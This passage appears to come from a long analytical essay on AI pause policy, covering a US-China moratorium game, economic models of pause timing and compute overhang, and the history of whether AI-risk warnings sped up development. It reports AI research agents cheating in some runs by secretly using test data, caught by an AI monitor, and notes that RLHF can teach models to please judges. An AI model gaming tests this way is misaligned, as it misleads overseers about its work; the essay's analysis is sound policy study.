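Racing also makes a state more likely to win. The size of this benefit depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about the technology. If two equally capable states make the same choice, each wins half the time. With *σ* = 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time. The table gives one state's expected result for three values of *C*, calculated from the paper's equations with *W* = 1.

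| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Only you race | Only the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If *C* is 1, you do better by racing whatever the other state does, although both states would be better off if both paused. If *C* is 5, you do better by doing the same as the other state, so your choice depends on whether you trust it to pause. If *C* is 10, you do better by pausing even if the other state races, because a second racer adds more danger than advantage.

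In general, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1,

where *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85 here), *B* is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For equal states with the figures above, the threshold is about 1.6. Pausing is better even against a rival that races when

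*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1,

which gives about 8.9. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. With *W* = 0.7 they are about 0.8 and 5.9.

A lead gives the stronger state more reason to pause and the weaker state more reason to race. Suppose one state would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. If its rival pauses, the leader should pause too, however large *C*, the harm from a disaster, is. If its rival races, the leader should still pause if *C* is above about 1. The weaker state should keep racing against a paused leader unless *C* is above about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion", because the weaker state sees the leader's caution as its chance to catch up. By widening the American lead, chip controls therefore make it safer for the United States to pause but give China more reason to refuse.

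A *C* of 10 means only that disaster is ten times as bad as victory is good, and most people would rate extinction far worse than that. Under the game's assumptions, governments therefore have a strong selfish reason to pause if they believe that the risk is 15 per cent and that pausing would remove it. The second condition is a large assumption, because a state that pauses and wins in the game always gets a safe superintelligence, whereas a real pause helps only if researchers use the time well. The game also has only two players, who each move once, and it treats each country as a single decision-maker with no elections.

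Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as worse than they once thought. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI and the new safety institutes in several countries. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which weakens this evidence. Rising concern among scientists and voters doesn't change how governments weigh that outcome until policymakers share it.

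### What Trump and Xi have agreed

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from getting worse. The channel might help prevent an AI accident from starting a war. It might also make later agreements easier if each side uses it to disclose failures it would otherwise hide.

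In Shenzhen in November, the United States and China agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement as a ban on launching a major military operation without human involvement, and said it would not affect competition between the two countries. It extends a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not limit how fast either country can build superintelligence.

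Neither agreement changes the choice in the moratorium game, since neither limits training or lets one country inspect the other's data centres. The United States also published its new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The two governments are evidently willing to cooperate on particular dangers while competing to develop the technology first.

Their next opportunity was the G20 summit, which the United States was due to host near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. A promise there to exchange information about the largest training runs would affect the pace of AI more than another statement about weapons, because neither country is likely to stop unless it can see that the other has stopped.

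## Whether a pause would give safety research useful time

A year's pause may delay superintelligence by much less than a year, because developers can make up lost time afterwards. Researchers may also learn little during the pause if they have no better models to study. The formula for useful time, (1 − *k*)*d*, accounts for the second problem, but using it requires knowing the delay *d*, which depends on what happens to chips and research methods during the pause.

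### Overhang

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what would happen if computers kept improving for years before anyone could write the software for a human-level AI. Whoever wrote it could immediately run many copies, or run it much faster than a human brain. The AI could then improve itself quickly and leave people little time to respond. If someone had written the same software earlier, it might have needed an enormous computer to run one slow copy.

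A pause could produce a similar jump in four steps.

1. Governments forbid large training runs, but companies keep buying chips to serve their customers.
2. Researchers find more efficient training methods in small experiments that are still legal.
3. When the pause ends, companies have more chips and better methods than before, so they can skip the model they would have trained next and build a much more capable one.
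4. Models that would have appeared over several years appear close together, and researchers have less time to study each one before the next.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made this objection to Grace's essay. He thought both the stored chips and stored methods would make it easier for an AI with bad goals to take over later. He also expected a slowdown to fall mostly on careful developers. For example, if the public demanded limits on "AGI companies", the limits might bind firms with safety teams and miss firms that say they only build powerful tools. A limit on training compute largely avoids this second problem because it applies to any large run, whatever the company calls its product. But it does nothing about overhang unless it also limits how many chips companies can collect.

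### How much delay a pause produces

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how late each milestone arrives if chips keep accumulating during a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that research capacity, meaning the amount of research a company's chips can support each month, grows exponentially at a rate *γ*. If the company stops now for *δ* months, a milestone that was *t* months away arrives after

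*T* = (1/*γ*) ln(e^(*γt*) + e^(*γδ*) − 1)

months. More capable models also speed up research, but they do so equally with or without a pause, so their effect cancels out.

Suppose a company's research capacity grows fivefold a year and it is 12 months from a milestone. On a convenient scale, reaching the milestone takes 5 − 1 = 4 units of research. If the company pauses research for the first six months while its capacity keeps growing, it loses √5 − 1 = 1.24 units, or nearly a third of the work. By the end of the year it works five times as fast as at the start, so making up the loss delays the milestone by only about 1.6 months. The company does all the research in 7.6 months instead of 12. If capacity doesn't grow during the pause, the milestone is the full six months late.

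The table gives the delay, in months, that a six-month pause causes.

| When the milestone was due | Capacity grows fivefold a year | Capacity doubles each year | Capacity frozen during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 6 months | 3.3 | 4.4 | 6 |
| In 12 months | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6 |
| In 24 months | 0.4 | 1.7 | 6 |

Gan uses the slower growth rate. He assumes that companies' computing power quadruples each year, but that four times as many chips only double the speed of research. At either rate, a pause delays distant milestones less than near ones. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months but did not call for a limit on chips, so a six-month pause would probably have delayed superintelligence by much less than six months.

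How much researchers learn during a pause also depends on how the chips are used. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses half of its chips for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety and the rest for customers. Moving the capabilities share to safety makes safety research about 2.2 times as fast. Giving all the chips to customers halves its speed rather than stopping it, because researchers can still learn something from models in use. If these rates held in the fivefold example, a pause that moved the capabilities share to safety would allow the equivalent of about 20.6 months of ordinary safety research before the milestone, compared with 12 months without a pause. A pause that gave all the chips to customers would allow only 10.6. A badly designed pause could therefore leave people knowing less about safety when the dangerous system arrives than if there had been no pause.

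A company could also follow its original schedule after the pause instead of catching up. If its computing power quadrupled during a one-year pause, it could run exactly one year late by using an eighth of its chips for capabilities research instead of half. Gan calls this a replay. It would free the chips in the overhang for safety research, but somebody would have to enforce the slower pace after the pause, when companies can go fastest.

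### When a pause lowers the risk

Gan follows Bostrom in dividing the danger into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of creating a more capable model, and it depends on how far developers go, not how fast. Bostrom compared step hazard to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the risk. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard keeps adding up while existing models remain in use.

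The figures are mostly judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It expects 18 months to pass, at full speed, between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. It puts the chance of a catastrophe in that period at 75 per cent, or about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would also lower the chance to 40 per cent, which implies that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Nobody has measured any of this, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are far below 75 per cent.

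In the simplest version of the model, where the company resumes at its old pace, a short pause lowers the total risk if

*mA* > *w*,

where *m* is the rate at which a month of research reduces later danger, *A* is the danger still to come, and *w* is the monthly danger of keeping the current model in use. Gan measures *A* as cumulative hazard, on a scale where a 75 per cent risk is about 1.39. At the start of the 18 months, the benefit is 0.086 × 1.39, or about 0.12, and the cost is about 0.002. By month 16 the cost is larger, because the current model is already dangerous and little danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

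A 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent if the chips used for capabilities work are moved to safety work and a replay follows. If the chips go to customers instead and the company resumes at full speed, even a well-timed year-long pause cuts the risk by only 12 percentage points.

Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by almost 5 points, because the company has more chips when it resumes and spends less time at the dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. A permanent slowdown that limits capabilities research to 7.7 per cent of the chips also raises it, by about 5 points, because it prolongs the time spent with dangerous models.

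In this result, overhang makes people safer, the opposite of what Shah feared. The result depends on the assumption that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one. That seems doubtful, because a company in a hurry has less time to test each model. Gan acknowledges that catching up after a pause could add risk if rushing makes each step more dangerous.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed capping the risk each company may create in a month, at 1 per cent for example. It thinks the leading country can delay for about a year before a rival catches up. Gan shows that no policy can keep both a cap like this and a one-year limit on delay if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as his scenario assumes. At 69 per cent or above, a year of pure safety research followed by a replay can keep both. Between 57 and 69 per cent, it is unknown whether any policy can. A government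 would have to commit to both limits before it knew how productive the research was, so the computing power it could leave for customers depends on how low a productivity it can rule out. If research might be only 69 per cent as productive as assumed, customers get no computing power for 30 months. If research is certain to be at least as productive as assumed, they can go without for 7.5 months and then get 39 per cent of the computing power, compared with their usual 45.

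### Early or late?

There are two good reasons to save a pause until AI is more capable. Researchers may learn faster from stronger models, and what they learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. The table shows how these possibilities affect the best time for a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario. Month 0 is when AI fully automates software engineering.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that carries over to the strongest models | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Fall in risk at the best month |
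|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 44 points | 44 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9 | 45 points | 48 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, and even there a pause at month 0 does only three points worse than one at the best time. Waiting too long would be much worse, because three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and nobody living through the period could be sure which month it was. The case for waiting is somewhat stronger if progress is slow. If the whole period took 36 months instead of 18, the best time to start a pause in the last row would be month 26, and starting at once would do about six points worse.

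Month 0 is later than the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. Amodei claims that a pause would have achieved little that year, which is compatible with pausing as soon as AI can do most of its own research. Some critics of a pause support his claim by noting that safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study before OpenAI released its GPT-3 language model in 2020. They add that MIRI's theoretical work from that period largely failed, by MIRI's own account.

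This is some evidence that *k* was close to one at the time, meaning a year's delay would have gained almost nothing. But very few people worked on the problem then. A pause today would also leave researchers with capable models to experiment on. The value of a long pause depends on how soon they would run out of useful things to learn from those models.

### Can AI do the safety research?

Stronger models might make safety research more productive by doing some of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each one, five copies of an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model to behave better.

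Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. They also hid one test for each behaviour from the agents, to find out whether a method had changed the model's behaviour or only taught it to pass the known tests.

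The top-scoring method improved the result on the secret test for all ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

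The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best score, while each person submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven behaviours, where no human proposal improved the scores without harming the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues don't present this as a direct contest between people and AI, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by secretly using test data, and excluded those runs.

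The agents worked only on problems that people already know how to measure. A superintelligence that hides its intentions is dangerous because the usual tests might not reveal them, and without a way to measure this problem, researchers have no score for agents to improve. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" and notes that the project did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

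The experiment did not compare older agents with newer ones, so it is only indirect evidence that safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. It still makes that more plausible, because no AI could have run a research project like this in 2023. It also suggests that chips could partly replace researchers' time, which would make the spare chips from a pause more valuable. In a version of Gan's model where safety research speeds up with total computing power, a year's pause that moves chips to safety lowers the risk by 68 points instead of 55. If a fifth of the computing power spent on safety also makes AI more capable, the benefit drops to 49 points.

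### How long could two rivals keep a pause going?

Growing computing power makes a pause harder to sustain, even if two governments agreed to one. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a second country to the model, six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. At first, the follower makes about four-fifths of its progress by learning from the leader's work, but it has less left to learn as it gets closer.

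If both countries pause, the gap between their best models stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it starts after a year in which both comply, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to notice a secret project would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause but not a year later. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need 4.4 months even if it started cheating on the first day.

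The risks below are based on the same 75 per cent estimate for the leader's own development. Gan assumes that nobody cheats and that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The middle column shows the risk if the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes developing AI that beats top experts, for instance because that AI protects everyone. The last column shows the risk if the danger continues until both countries have finished.

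| What the countries do | Risk of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both continue until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80 per cent | 99 per cent |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7 per cent | 79 per cent |

The assumption about how the danger ends affects the risk more than the choice between racing and pausing does. Without that assumption, even two years of joint restraint leaves a risk of 79 per cent, mainly because the follower then builds dangerous systems with weaker safety methods. If the follower could use half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk after a pause by the leader alone would fall from 94 to 47 per cent. Publishing safety research could therefore be as important as pausing.

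In the more hopeful case, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a risk of 27 per cent, hardly better than the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. An agreement's main advantage is that it can last longer. A leader that pauses alone for more than a year loses its lead, whereas a three-year joint pause lowers the risk to about 2 per cent.

A rival also changes which kind of slowdown is best. In the same hopeful case, a monthly cap on the leader's risk raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end, when both countries' models are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period, by using a twentieth of the leader's chips for capabilities research and a quarter for safety, lowers the worldwide risk to 41 per cent.

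Gan then asks how long both countries would find it worthwhile to pay for inspections. As the time needed to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating faster, which costs more. With his invented values for winning, surviving and inspecting, cooperation can last until about month 19. It lasts until month 32 if inspections cost half as much, and can't start at all if they cost twice as much. If the follower also agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, the limit moves from month 19 to about month 25. The exact dates mean little, but they suggest that inspections that work at the beginning wouldn't be enough to sustain a pause of several years. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

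Freezing the number of chips in both countries would prevent much of the overhang and stop chip growth from making cheating quicker, though training methods would still improve. It would also deprive safety researchers of the spare chips they need for a replay, and customers would have to share a fixed supply.

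## Whether warnings have sped up AI development

People who warn about a dangerous technology usually have to explain why it would be powerful, and some of their listeners may decide to build it. Letters and testimony can show that a warning led someone to make that decision, but not that the technology arrived sooner as a result, because that depends on how long other people would have taken to do the same work. If a rival would have taken the same step six months later, the warning brought later progress forward by at most six months.

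### Szilard and the atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard is the usual example. He secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and after German chemists discovered fission, he urged other physicists to keep related results out of journals. In August 1939, fearing a German bomb, he helped persuade Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt to warn him and recommend American research. In July 1945 he circulated a petition, signed by about 70 scientists, against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. He may have started the project he later tried to restrain, but this sequence of events doesn't prove it.

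Katja Grace studied the episode for MIRI and reached less dramatic conclusions, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. The patent did not keep the idea secret or interest the military. Szilard did get physicists to withhold many sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. That paper led several countries to start weapons programmes. Grace thought Szilard's secrecy had probably slowed the German project somewhat, though the Germans ended up far behind for other reasons.

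Secrecy of this kind was what Yudkowsky calls a unanimous strategy, because one refusal was enough to end it. It might not have gained much time anyway. The historian Alex Wellerstein quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who believed that Americans would have found fission within weeks if the Germans had not published.

After Einstein's letter, Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which got $6,000 for research. Grace found no sign that this committee caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, also doubts that the letter changed much. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and by early 1941 the committee had failed to convince the officials in charge of wartime science that a bomb was worth trying to build. British findings prompted the acceleration. Britain's MAUD Committee had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans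 thought, and the physicist Mark Oliphant took this news to the United States. In late 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the work away from the uranium committee and sped it up.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History disagrees and calls the letter "vital" because it led to the committee and later to full development. But the letter could have come before full development without being necessary for it, and Wellerstein's account explains why little happened for two years.

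The MAUD Committee itself began with a warning. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that Germany might be working on a bomb. They calculated that about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium might be enough for one, whereas Einstein's letter had described a weapon that might be too heavy for an aeroplane. So their warning, rather than Einstein's, probably brought the bomb forward, and it included a calculation that made the weapon look practical.

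The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) advises against using the atomic bomb's history as a guide to other technologies, though he thinks it can suggest possible dangers. One difference is that the early writers on superintelligence had no method for building it. They could speed it up by getting talented people and investors interested, but they had no technical result comparable to the Frisch and Peierls calculation to share.

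### DeepMind and Altman's remark

In August 2010 Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. There they met Peter Thiel, an investor who helped fund the institute. Thiel became one of the first backers of DeepMind, the company Legg and Hassabis founded that year with Mustafa Suleyman.

In February 2023, Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (tweet reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman is well placed to know why he started OpenAI. But he was also teasing a man who had publicly accused him of endangering everyone, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe because Yudkowsky never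 built a large model.

The conference seems to have given DeepMind's founders an investor rather than the idea. Legg had already been interested in AGI for about ten years and had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Without Thiel, they might have spent months or years looking for money, since few investors would fund AGI research in 2010. But neural networks became commercially attractive anyway after one easily won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Google hired the winners the next year and bought DeepMind in 2014. Google would probably have built a strong AI laboratory without DeepMind, so any effect the conference had on when superintelligence arrives is probably smaller than its effect on when DeepMind started.

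Fear of AI also led Elon Musk to invest in DeepMind. He put in $5 million in 2013, according to *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023). He has said he wanted to keep an eye on AI. In 2014 he said publicly that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat.

### OpenAI

The evidence about motives is much better for OpenAI, because Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes one from 25 May 2015, in which Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

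A month later Altman proposed that the project create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He and Musk had also been planning a public letter on regulation. Altman wanted to release it only after the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed.

These emails suggest that fear of AI led to OpenAI only when combined with the belief that nobody could prevent AI. A rich man who feared AI and thought governments could stop it might have paid for lobbyists instead. Yudkowsky had argued that people should work on safety because bans were hopeless, but a reader with enough money could also conclude that he should build the AI himself.

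Altman was writing to a possible donor whose fears he knew, so the emails are better evidence of Musk's motives than of Altman's. However, Altman had described similar fears on his blog three months earlier. The court testimony is less reliable, because each man had a legal reason to describe his motives as noble. Musk told the jury that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). Altman testified that the founders did not want any one person to control AGI (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle which of them was right.

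The emails also show how a laboratory founded out of fear can intensify competition. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits large counteroffers, OpenAI raised each recruit's salary by $100,000. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, replied that the company could become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime.

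Bidding for the same few researchers may only move them between laboratories. ChatGPT is stronger evidence that OpenAI changed the pace of AI development. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot that it did not release to the general public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced a competing product within about ten weeks. Google could evidently have moved sooner but saw no need to, so OpenAI probably started the commercial race earlier than it would otherwise have begun.

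Nobody knows how much warnings have sped up AI development. If spending on AI doubles every year, an event that permanently raises it by 20 per cent makes it reach each later level about three months sooner, and an event that doubles it makes it reach them a year sooner. The effect on when superintelligence arrives could be smaller still, because chips would have kept improving without OpenAI, and a race that began later would have started with better ones.

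Musk thinks he helped speed up AI. In March 2023 he said, "I fear I may have done some things to accelerate it" (Fortune, 2023). In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with *The Economist*, he said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later departure from it, had unintentionally accelerated AI. He also argued that all roads lead to acceleration, so one can either be sad about it or join in. That conclusion is convenient for the owner of an AI company, but his account of what happened after 2015 fits the other evidence.

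### xAI

Musk incorporated X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the appearance of the letter calling for a pause, which he signed. Dawn describes him as joining the race by creating xAI after he signed, but the letter could at most have affected his timing. When he introduced the company in July, he said he wanted to build a good AGI and not be a spectator, according to Fortune, so his general fear of AI may have contributed to xAI.

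xAI also mattered less than OpenAI because several well-funded companies were already racing by 2023. A warning is most likely to attract new builders while few people take the technology seriously. Today's campaigners can hardly tell Google or its investors anything new about how valuable AI might be.

Governments may be different, because they could still spend far more on AI, and an official who hears that superintelligence could give one country permanent control of the world may decide to build it first. President Trump already talks about winning superintelligence. But AI companies and their investors have also told him how powerful it will be, so his enthusiasm is poor evidence about the effect of warnings.

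### Does alignment research speed up AI?

Safety researchers might also speed up AI by inventing methods that make it more useful. The main dispute is over reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

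Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed this approach in 2017 as safety research, since people can often recognise good behaviour they can't define in code. It was also commercially useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. The simplest plans for alignment require people to judge what an AI does and train it on those judgments, so researchers needed a working version to study. He thought RLHF had added little to AI's commercial value, because a model trained to imitate good answers would be nearly as useful. He also argued that withholding RLHF would create an overhang, in which people underestimated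 AI for longer and then invested more suddenly.

A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which the critic thought differed from GPT-3 almost only in its use of RLHF. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as an extra $10 billion or so of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The critic attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

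That probably gives RLHF too much credit. ChatGPT used a newer model than GPT-3, and anyone could try it free in a web browser. OpenAI had been selling developers access to models trained on human feedback since January 2022 without setting off a race. It later disclosed that it had trained some of those models without reinforcement learning, by having them imitate highly rated answers, which supports Christiano's point about simpler methods.

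Another participant in the discussion asked who would have invented RLHF if safety researchers hadn't. This participant thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used the same method or something equally good without them. If so, even a $10 billion effect would mostly have happened anyway, a little later, and the safety researchers would be responsible only for the time between their discovery and his.

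A method like RLHF is worth inventing if it brings the safety date forward by more than the build date. RLHF's value for safety is also in doubt, because a model trained to win approval may learn to please its judges instead of telling them the truth. Christiano himself warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. A researcher who worries about speeding up AI can leave companies to develop the methods their products need, and work on the failures those methods don't fix.

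### What else the warnings produced

The same warnings helped create the field of AI safety. A speaker on the podcast episode *The Scouts* said that in the early 2010s most AI researchers either ignored the danger or feared that talking about it would hurt their funding. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference that brought these researchers together with people who were worried about the danger, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research that month. The companies founded partly out of fear of AI later employed many safety researchers, including the inventors of RLHF.

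Warnings have probably also increased the demand for regulation. In March 2026 the institute helped coordinate a declaration of 34 principles on AI that unions, churches, progressives and conservatives signed. Dawn reported that the declaration calls for criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

These benefits also have to be compared with what would have happened without the warnings. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had written about machines escaping human control decades before Yudkowsky, and capable models would eventually have frightened some of their builders. Without earlier warnings, a safety field would probably have started later and had less time to work before the models became powerful. Worries about jobs and electricity bills would have created some demand for regulation anyway, but probably not for limits on training a superintelligence.

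## Whether campaigning wins allies or loses them

A public warning about superintelligence may persuade some listeners and convince others that the subject is nonsense. Advocates of earlier technologies had this problem, as Drexler did with chemists over nanotechnology. People worried about AI have argued since at least 2010 about whether they are driving away the scientists, donors and voters they need.

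### The dispute of 2010

In the summer of 2010, a graduate student in mathematics accused the Singularity Institute of driving away potential allies. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* argued that people who find a speaker's claims unbelievable come to dislike whatever else the speaker supports, so a speaker who puts off enough people can leave the world less prepared for a danger, even if the warning is true. The student's main example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, a colleague would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Most of the able people the student knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe him, and the student thought this had made them less willing to consider risks to humanity.

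The student concluded that donations to the institute probably did harm, and advised against donating until its staff took more care. Carl Shulman, who had written with Yudkowsky, agreed that the institute had done some damage but thought it had done more good.

Their disagreement depends on what share of the people put off by a strange claim would otherwise have helped, which nobody had measured. Suppose 1,000 people hear the claim, 20 become supporters and 200 dismiss the subject. The speaker gains 20 supporters and loses 10 if 5 per cent of those 200 would otherwise have helped, but loses 30 if 15 per cent would have. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, apparently thought the share was close to zero, because he considered anyone who reacted that way too irrational to be useful. That might be true of research on Friendly AI, but a campaign also needs money and votes from people who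 judge ideas by who holds them.

The student's evidence came from a circle of acquaintances, and in 2014 the student added a note saying that the post had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the institute. The student had followed the post with several other critical posts, and soon decided that these had failed in much the same way. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, the student admits the irony of having neglected public relations after telling others to mind theirs.

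At least one important donor did not react as the student feared. GiveWell (2010), which evaluates charities, thought AI carried enormous risks and regretted that many people laughed at the subject, but it didn't think the institute was a good place to give money.

### Karnofsky's criticism

GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained this judgment at length two years later (Karnofsky 2012). He had two kinds of objection, one of which was about AI. He thought that even if 100 leading experts had checked a proof that an AI was Friendly, switching it on would have an over 90 per cent chance of causing disaster, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the institute had overlooked "tool" AI, which would work out an answer and display it without acting on it, as Google Maps does with a route.

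Karnofsky's other objections were about the institute. It had few impressive endorsements, and he doubted that its two best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, agreed with its main argument. Its staff seemed to blame disagreement on other people's inferior rationality instead of improving their own arguments. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He advised people who cared about the cause to keep their money in a fund for later use.

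Muehlhauser, who had recently become director, saw a draft and agreed with much of it, generally finding the complaints either right or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took over. Most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. Some readers admired this candour, but another thought the institute seemed to be boasting that it was no longer incompetent.

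Yudkowsky held to his position on tool AI, replying that calling a system a tool does not make it much easier to get the mathematics right. A system administrator added that he routinely let a program act by itself once its answers had proved reliable. AI companies have since done the same with chatbots, many of which now work as agents.

Karnofsky had called reducing extinction risks a promising cause even while he advised against funding MIRI. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters was over whether a tiny chance of an enormous success justifies a donation. By 2016 he regarded AI risk as a priority, and Open Philanthropy, which he led, gave MIRI $500,000 that year. So MIRI's faults cost it money but did not turn him against the cause. But he was an unusually patient reader, and people who stopped thinking about AI risk after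 hearing one odd claim did not write essays explaining why.

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But they signed after ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to say whether better advocacy in 2010 would have won over the scientists any sooner.

### The quarrel over present harms

Other possible allies study the harm AI does now, such as reproducing racial bias in official decisions or helping people make deepfake pornography. Many of them resent the warnings about extinction. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. In a reply titled *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it.

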